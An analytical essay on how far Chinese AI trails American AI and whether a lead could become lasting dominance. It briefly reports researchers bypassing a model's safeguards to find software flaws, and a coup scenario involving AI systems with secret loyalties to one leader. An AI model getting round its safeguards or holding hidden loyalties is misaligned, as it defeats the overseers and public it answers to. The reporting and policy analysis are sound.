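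Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, and they tend to shrink as both sides approach a perfect score. For example, a model that scores 94% is three points behind one that scores 97% but makes twice as many mistakes.

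The gap also varies by task. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios judged in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had nearly erased the American lead. The analyst scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 came third on a broad third-party index. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

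Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

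All these measurements compare released models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that American laboratories use stronger models internally. The lag between the best models in each country may therefore be longer than measured. But Chinese laboratories may also be holding models back. Harithas warned in his CSIS paper that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years after it happened.

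### DeepSeek as a test case

Few people had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, came out that January. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (137) and the full o1 from December (143). DeepSeek was therefore between one and four months behind OpenAI.

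DeepSeek was closest to the frontier when it became famous, and then it lost ground. Its V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 145, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April. That is a lag of seven and a half months, close to the eight months that CAISI measured for V4 the following spring.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train and V3.2 about 4.2 × 10^24, so DeepSeek hardly increased the size of its training runs during 2025. That may be why its score rose by only five points while the best American score rose by about eleven over roughly the same period. DeepSeek's gain must have come mostly from better methods, better data or copying. The small increase in compute fits the view that a shortage of chips was holding DeepSeek back, though the company could also have chosen to keep its models cheap.

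### Why a wide compute gap can give a short lag

A simple formula connects the compute gap to the capability lag. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its developer's effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Effective compute grows g-fold a year in both countries, and the United States always has R times as much as China. China then reaches today's American level when its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R. If that takes L years:

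g^L = R

L = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's raw compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If better methods also made each chip 2.5 times as productive every year, g would be 4 × 2.5 = 10 for a lab like OpenAI.

| American advantage (R) | What it compares | Lag if g is 3 | Lag if g is 10 |
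|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Compute at the end of 2025, with smuggled and rented chips | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 7 | The same, without rented chips | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 25 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | Nvidia's and Huawei's projected output in 2028 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so widening the gap adds little to the lag. If g is 10, the US government would have to make the gap ten times as wide to add one year to the lag.

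The formula can also be used to estimate g from the measured lag. A lag of eight months with a gap of five to one implies a g of about 11 (5^(12/8)). If raw compute grows fourfold a year, methods would have to improve 2.8-fold a year to explain the rest. With a gap of seven to one, they would have to improve 4.6-fold. So ordinary growth in compute and improvement in shared methods could account for most or all of the measured lag, particularly if the smaller gap is correct.

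The formula's assumptions do not fully match the real situation. China has been adding compute more slowly than the United States, so R is probably rising. If American effective compute grew tenfold a year and Chinese only fivefold, R would double every year, and each doubling would add about five months to the time China needed to reach the latest American level. The formula also leaves out differences in talent and data, and it uses national totals even though individual laboratories train the models.

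A general slowdown in compute growth would make the same gap last longer. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry only until they use most of the world's AI chips, which could happen within a few years. If g then fell from 10 to 5, a gap of seven to one would mean a lag of 1.2 years instead of 0.8, because China's compute would take longer to grow sevenfold. But if money or electricity ran short mainly in the United States, R would shrink as well.

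### Catching up by copying

Some Chinese models have improved faster than shared methods alone would explain. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5 had come out less than six months earlier and scored only two points higher, but it may have taken eleven times as many operations. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, they would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may look better on tests than it is in use. The gap may also exist because Moonshot learned from its rivals' models.

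Laboratories that are behind can narrow the gap through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects its answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model learns directly from good answers, which the original could produce only after a much more expensive process of trial and error. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account is not neutral.

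Distillation can keep a follower close behind but is unlikely to put it in front, since the new model learns from one that already exists. If copying determines the lag, chip controls matter less than the formula suggests. Any laboratory with enough chips to train the copy would lag by however long it took to get access to the leading model, collect its answers and train on them, whether the leader had seven times as much compute or seventy. Preventing copying would then lengthen the lag more than tightening chip controls would.

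Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories in late 2026. If their lag grows over the next year while the compute gap stays about the same, that would be good evidence that copying had kept the lag short.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. China would soon catch up with a slower United States if the homegrown part is large, but Chinese progress would slow too if most of the capability is derived.

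Open-weight models also spread capability, but Chinese laboratories now have less to gain from American open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out the same week. By early 2026, Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Zhipu had released much stronger open-weight models, which other Chinese laboratories can build on instead.

Falling costs help the follower use what it has learned. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the American budget for running models could afford almost twice as much work of the same quality as the United States could a year earlier (13/7 ≈ 1.9). The United States would have moved on to better models by then, but chip controls could not keep an existing capability scarce for long.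 CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although prices may not reflect how much compute a model uses.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Copying and falling costs narrow the gap between the two sides, but AI that does AI research could widen it if the side with the better models can use them to improve its AI faster.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, a model eight months behind would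 have a horizon about 4.7 times shorter (2^(8/3.6)), or nearly six hours. Chinese researchers would therefore also get a good deal of help from their own models.

METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

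Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Because this evidence covers one company over one year, it is a weak basis for predicting competition between two countries.

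Suppose, though, that American laboratories kept progressing at twice the old rate while Chinese laboratories stayed at the old rate, starting eight months behind.

| Time since the American speed-up | Age of the American model that China matches | Time China needs to reach the current American level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 months | 8 months |
| One year | 10 months | 20 months |
| Two years | 16 months | 32 months |

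The middle column shows the lag as analysts usually measure it. It grows by only two months in the first year, while the time China needs to catch up more than doubles. A real change like this could therefore go almost unnoticed at first.

But Chinese laboratories might go through the same acceleration eight months later. The lag would then stay at eight months, although American models would be further ahead in capability because each month would bring more progress. The lag would grow only if the acceleration depended on something that Chinese laboratories lack.

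A shortage of compute could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. AI systems that do research as thousands of copies need chips to run on, and more chips for the experiments they propose. A laboratory short of chips would run fewer copies and have fewer results for them to learn from. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the acceleration depends on compute.

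Secrecy could lengthen the lag too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to hold back information that could speed up other developers. If Chinese laboratories get new methods d years late, and those methods multiply effective compute by a every year, the formula becomes:

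L = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln g

With R at 7, g at 10 and a at 2.5, a six-month delay raises the lag from 10 months to about 12.5. A two-year delay raises it to nearly 20 months, the same effect as multiplying the compute gap by six. American companies would struggle to keep methods secret for two years, because researchers change jobs, spies steal documents and other laboratories often have the same idea.

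### One laboratory or the whole country?

Harithas argues that China needs only enough compute for one leading laboratory. Figures for individual laboratories support this argument better than national totals do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, which was 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The compute located in China was equivalent to about two million H100s. A single Chinese laboratory with all of it would have had more compute than OpenAI.

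With half of China's chips, the laboratory would have faced a gap of 1.7 to 1, which the formula converts to a lag of about three months if g is 10. The gap is widening. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, it will end the year with 6.8 million H100e, while all of China will have about 3.7 million. A laboratory with half of China's chips would then face a gap of 3.7 to 1, or a lag of about seven months.

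Concentration might stop working even before 2030, when Harithas expects a single model to need millions of chips. About 29,000 H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed could have trained GPT-5 in 90 days, so several Chinese companies could have managed a run of that size. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, may have taken almost eight times as much compute. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year from there, one in mid-2027 would need 3.5 to 5.4 million H100e for 90 days, which is about as much as all of China will have at the end of 2026.

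The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with roughly 1/86 of the training compute, although Epoch AI marks its estimate of Grok 4's compute as speculative. A well-run Chinese laboratory might stay close to the frontier without matching the largest American runs, at least while it can learn from American models.

Giving one laboratory most of China's chips would also create problems. Chinese chips from different companies do not work well together, and the government would have to take many of them from ByteDance, Alibaba and others that use them to serve customers. Gul sees China's strength in its dozens of capable laboratories, compared with three leading ones in the United States. The government would also have to choose the right laboratory, and few officials would have chosen DeepSeek in 2023.

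Even with a successful laboratory, China would not be able to use AI as much as the United States does, because companies and armed forces need chips for every copy of a model they run. Demand for those chips is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI attributes a rise of about 30% in AI chip rental prices largely to Anthropic and OpenAI. Laboratories with few chips have to choose between serving customers and developing the next model.

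More compute can partly make up for a weaker model, but it takes a lot. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model completed it in seven of ten. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, Kimi K3 would need ten attempts for a 65% chance of at least one success, close to the American model's 70% on a single attempt. China would have to make ten times as many attempts with less compute. The simulation also had no defenders, and in a real network each failed attempt could reveal the attack.

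How much total compute matters therefore depends on what a country wants from AI. A single well-equipped laboratory may be enough to find a new drug or design a weapon, because others can use the result without running the model again. A country that wanted to automate much of its office work would need enough chips to run millions of copies of a model every day. The American advantage there would last as long as the compute gap, even if Chinese models were just as good.

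## Could a lead in AI become lasting dominance by one nation?

A country with far more AI than its rivals could be richer and better armed without being able to give them orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage big enough to do that a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what is sufficient depends on the situation. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

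Bostrom thought much would depend on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first project could finish before the second one starts if this takes days or weeks, but several projects would probably make the transition at around the same time if it takes many years. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, so the present lead would be decisive only if the transition were very fast or the United States extended its lead.

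### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not have to threaten anyone. The research group Forethought asks whether the leader in AI could simply grow until other economies hardly mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from a feedback loop. Today, a rich country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, it could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then keep accelerating. In Forethought's simplified model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that output after t years is:

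Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose country A starts with an output of 2 and grows 4% a year at first, while country B starts with an output of 1 and grows 2% (so k is 0.02). After 20 years:

A: 2 / (1 − 0.02 × 2 × 20) = 10

B: 1 / (1 − 0.02 × 1 × 20) ≈ 1.7

A was twice as large as B and is now six times as large. (The formula gives A an infinite output after 25 years, so it can only describe a limited period.)

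Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, but the United States alone would first have to raise its own share above half.

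Forethought thinks a lead in AI could become lasting dominance by one nation, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the US 73% of world output. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and describes American dominance in AI as the administration's aim.

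But Britain never came close to outgrowing the world. Even at its peak, it produced only about a tenth of world output. Britain tried to keep its technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the workings of a cotton mill, and built one in Rhode Island. By the early twentieth century, American and German industry had overtaken Britain's.

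### How fast, and for how long?

An example with constant growth rates shows how demanding the argument is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that powerful AI might make sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year possible. Suppose a country starts with 26% of world output, about the American share, and grows 20% a year while everyone else grows 3%. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at 26/74, or about 0.351. To have 90% of world output, it needs a ratio of 90/10, or 9:

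0.351 × (1.20 / 1.03)^t = 9

t = ln(9 / 0.351) / ln(1.20 / 1.03) ≈ 21 years

At 10% annual growth, the country would take about 49 years to reach 90% of world output. It would pass half after 16 years at that rate, or after seven years at 20% growth. A coalition that started with 55% would reach 90% in 13 years at 20% growth.

If the leader's economy grew 20% a year for 21 years, it would become 46 times as large. China averaged about 10% for three decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed abroad. The leader in AI would have to grow twice as fast without a more advanced country to copy. Machines would have to do most physical work as well as office work, and supplies of electricity, metals and factory equipment would have to grow almost as fast as the economy. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

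It is even harder to see why other countries would keep growing at 3%. If they adopted the same technology after a delay and then matched the leader's growth, the leader's share would stop rising. The table shows where it would settle.

| Leader's growth | Its share if others follow after 8 months | Its share if others follow after 5 years | Time to reach 90% if others never follow |
|---|---|---|---|
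| 10% a year | 27% | 33% | 49 years |
| 20% a year | 28% | 43% | 21 years |
| Doubling every year | 35% | 91% | 5 years |
| Doubling every month | 99% | Over 99% | 5 months |

The same delay produces a larger gap when growth is faster. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where the leader gets further ahead in metres even though the gap in seconds stays the same.

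At the growth rates Amodei suggests, an eight-month lag would barely change a country's share of the world economy. A lag that short would let the leader become dominant only if output doubled every few weeks. Forethought thinks such growth may be possible at the limits of technology, but it estimates that machines and factories would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, the leader would have to keep its technology from other countries for about five years to become dominant.

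### Could the leader keep the technology to itself?

Forethought doubts that a lead in AI would become lasting dominance by default. Rivals can learn from the leader's announcements, train models on its models' answers, and take its robots apart to see how they work. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are abroad. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

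A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, so foreign governments would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and other countries didn't attack it or cut off its trade. This secrecy might protect research methods, but it would do less to protect products. A country that hides its best machines from customers also gives up much of the income from selling them.

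In Forethought's most likely scenario, the United States and its allies extend their chip controls and together outgrow authoritarian countries. Chip controls have an advantage over secrecy because a stolen model still needs chips to run.

Forethought also considers how a temporary lead could become permanent. Growth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, and the countries behind would catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so catching up in technology would not be enough if the leader had already taken control of most of the energy and materials in the solar system. In a discussion published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson explain why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. But rockets are only a small part of what a country would need to take control of those resources, and other countries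 would have many years to object or to launch their own rockets.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's more immediate proposal is for democracies to stop selling China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, which he considers perhaps the most important single action they can take. He thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. Democracies would use the time to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services with AI. He writes that if they achieved predominance, they could defend themselves against autocracies and contain them.

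He imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one state's military controlled one and other states had nothing comparable, he thinks a conflict would be like a war between humans and mice. He also worries that using AI to do AI research could give the leader a runaway advantage.

A coalition would overcome two of Forethought's obstacles, because its members would start with more than half of world output and would have the lithography machines, memory and factories that the United States lacks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and Rhodium Group thinks only a coalition can match China's scale.

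But a coalition that succeeded might not stay together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought answers that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the members together, or that they could use AI to make binding promises.

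Washington is building a coalition called Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain, and it does not fit Amodei's description well. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The Thai news agency InfoQuest lists the eight as Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

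The last two are monarchies, and Amodei worries that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June only after France dropped its objections. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, including those on ASML's machines. So Washington has gained members partly by not asking them for the controls that Amodei's strategy needs.

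### Countries that depend on American AI

Most countries don't have leading AI models or control a chokepoint in the supply chain. So the United States could have much more power over them than over China, and in June 2026 they saw how suddenly it could use that power.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

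The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find flaws in software. Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

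European governments had no say in the US export controls on Anthropic. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At their summit in Évian, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to restricted models (Clubic, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, 2026). Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). When Roberto Viola, a senior EU official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, which he did not get.

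Reiners thinks the administration panicked over a security report and used the only legal tool it had, and that Europeans were wrong to see this as a test of a "kill switch". He argues that the administration could coerce allies in ways that did less damage to American companies. The order also cut off American users and lasted 18 days, which supports his view. But even if the government didn't intend to cut off its allies, it could do so deliberately. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that Washington had still not published its new framework for AI models, which left it unclear whether companies could share the models with foreign governments.

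How much a cutoff would hurt depends on what the country has been getting from the United States.

| What a country gets | How soon a cutoff would hurt | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of American models over the internet | The same day | Open-weight models, mostly Chinese and some months behind |
| Rented computing power | When the provider ends access | Its own chips, if it has enough |
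| New AI chips | Over several years, as its existing chips age | Huawei's chips, which are slower and scarce |

Access to models can be cut off quickly, but customers can switch to others that are nearly as good. Reiners expects Chinese open-weight models to be tempting for Europe, because they are much cheaper and the US government cannot switch them off. The EU and Canada are also working together to find alternatives. Cutting off chips takes longer, but chips are much harder to replace, since Huawei cannot even meet Chinese demand.

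Anton Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries without frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and miss most of its benefits. He advises them to find a place in the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. A country that only buys chips has little to bargain with, and the United States could probably demand a lot from it as long as China had no chips to spare.

### Why chips suit continued denial

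A country that has learned to build an atomic bomb keeps the knowledge indefinitely, while a country that imports oil burns it within months. AI chips are somewhere in between. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, because some chips fail and because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. If a country receives a steady supply of chips, its stock eventually settles at:

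stock = annual supply × useful life

If chips last five years, supply stays at its 2026 level, and 72% of the 23 million H100e Nvidia supplies each year go to the United States, the American stock would settle at about 83 million. Chinese designers add about 1.1 million H100e a year, which would give China about 5.5 million. The American advantage would grow to 15 to 1, from about 5 to 1 at the end of 2025, when China's total included smuggled and rented chips. Washington would need to prevent smuggled chips from being replaced as they wear out, but it would not need to find or confiscate them.

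A country that can't buy more chips also falls behind before its existing ones wear out. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that started with 5% of it would have 0.3% after three years.

However, the short life of chips also makes a lead easier to lose. If Washington relaxed its controls for two years, Chinese companies could fill their data centres with chips newer than most of those in America. A supplier therefore has to keep refusing to sell year after year, and the refusal stops mattering once the buyer can make enough chips itself. Refusing to sell also doesn't remove what the buyer has already learned or the models it has trained, which don't wear out and can be copied.

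### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has tried before to turn a technological lead into lasting control of supply. In 1944, it set up a trust with Britain to buy up the world's best uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed that a shortage of ore would help keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb for as long as 20 years. But Soviet geologists found enough uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and spies supplied the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States.

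America's nuclear monopoly gave it little control even while it lasted. In 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin although it had no atomic bombs and the United States had about 50. American leaders were reluctant to start another war, and their bombs might not have been enough to win one.

The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In 1946, it proposed that an international authority take over atomic energy, after which the United States would destroy its bombs. The plan failed because Stalin expected opponents to outvote the Soviet Union, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. The same article says Bostrom thinks an AI system in America's position might behave differently, because people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it and an AI system might not.

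Uranium was a poor chokepoint because many countries have some. EUV machines are a much better one, and AI can also pay for itself, while a bomb is useful only as a threat. But the American nuclear monopoly shows that confident estimates of a rival's delay can be wrong. It also shows that an ally denied a technology can develop its own. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but Congress made it illegal to share the technology with them in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

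### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

China has around 600 nuclear warheads, and Russia has several thousand. A country with better AI would have to neutralise such weapons before it could safely attack. Amodei thinks powerful AI might make this possible, perhaps by finding missile submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or disabling the satellites that detect a launch. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible.

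The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, since one missed submarine could destroy several cities. But nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Amodei's other concern is harder to answer. An AI-driven campaign of surveillance and propaganda might take over a country without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. Economic growth wouldn't provide such a moment either, since no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over the size of a rival's economy.

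Nuclear weapons would do little to protect a country's share of the world economy, but they could protect its independence. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States could not make it give up its weapons. If China fell to 2% of world output but kept a nuclear force that could survive an attack, the United States would have a huge economic lead but still could not impose its will on every country.

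Rivals could also act earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage another's bid for AI dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought the major powers were already in it. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If each side knew that the other could do this, neither would gain by trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors still support chip controls, as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states.

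Large data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips in one place. But destroying it would only cause a delay, because Nvidia makes that much computing power in about 19 days. The buildings and power supply would take much longer to replace. A saboteur might have to strike repeatedly, and each attack would risk a war.

Deterrence also works best when both sides know which act will trigger a response. A nuclear test is easy to recognise, but AI improves in many small steps, and a rival might not know which one mattered until it was too late. The threat of sabotage is therefore less reliable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage is a bigger problem for a strategy that takes decades, as in the 21-year growth example, because rivals would have more chances to act.

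### Who would hold the power?

"American dominance" could mean control by the government, by a few companies or by a small group of people. The events of June 2026 suggest that the government has more power than the companies. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models.

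In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a decision companies had previously made. The article also quoted a White House official who denied that the White House approves releases. Companies that wanted early access as "trusted partners" were unsure what the programme involved, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

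Forethought considers whether one company could outgrow the world by itself. Such a company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips. Then it would need more factories and machines than everyone else combined, who have about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up, its machines would have to double every month:

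$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Forethought thinks this is unlikely but not impossible. The company would also need the government not to intervene, and the June order makes that hard to imagine.

A more serious possibility is that a small group inside the government or a company uses AI to seize power. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson describes three ways this could happen. AI systems in the armed forces or government could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's. The podcast gives an estimate of about 10% for such a coup within 30 years.

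This danger is connected to the outgrowth argument. Forethought thinks the United States is too divided, and has too many companies competing for foreign customers, to keep its technology at home for long. Excluding other democracies would also offend many Americans. A group that had seized power could override both the companies and the public. So some of the conditions that would make lasting dominance by one nation easiest to achieve would also make it most dangerous for that nation's own citizens.

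### Protection or danger?

People who want democracies to have a commanding lead mostly fear what would happen without one. Amodei's greatest worry is the Chinese government, which already uses AI for surveillance. Today, a dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse, but AI systems might not. An autocracy that used AI to watch every conversation and command armies of drones could be impossible to overthrow from inside. Amodei also thinks a balance of power would not be enough, because several strong autocracies could each oppress their own people permanently.

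In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that racing to artificial general intelligence is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system and the winner could lose control of what it had built. This objection is strongest if the lead is short and the leader feels it has no time for safety work. A longer lead could allow more caution, which is one reason some people who share Tegmark's concern still support chip controls.

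*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to dividing countries into democracies and autocracies. A government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else, so the article proposes judging countries by whether they are aggressive toward others. Under that test, the wars that democracies have started would count against them too. Amodei would probably reply that a repressive government with overwhelming power might become aggressive, and that its own citizens deserve protection in any case. But outsiders can't easily use force to help those citizens if their government has nuclear weapons.

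Amodei does not trust democracies with unlimited power either. He ranks them second on his list of dangers, ahead of AI companies like his own. He wants a ban on mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and he worries that a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He is not a neutral judge of how large the lead should be, because his company competes with the Chinese laboratories.

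The limits he proposes would have to be in place before one government gained a decisive advantage, since nobody could force it to accept them afterwards. Allies with chokepoints of their own could provide a further check. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could each still withhold something the United States needed, Washington would find it harder to abuse a lead in AI or make it permanent.
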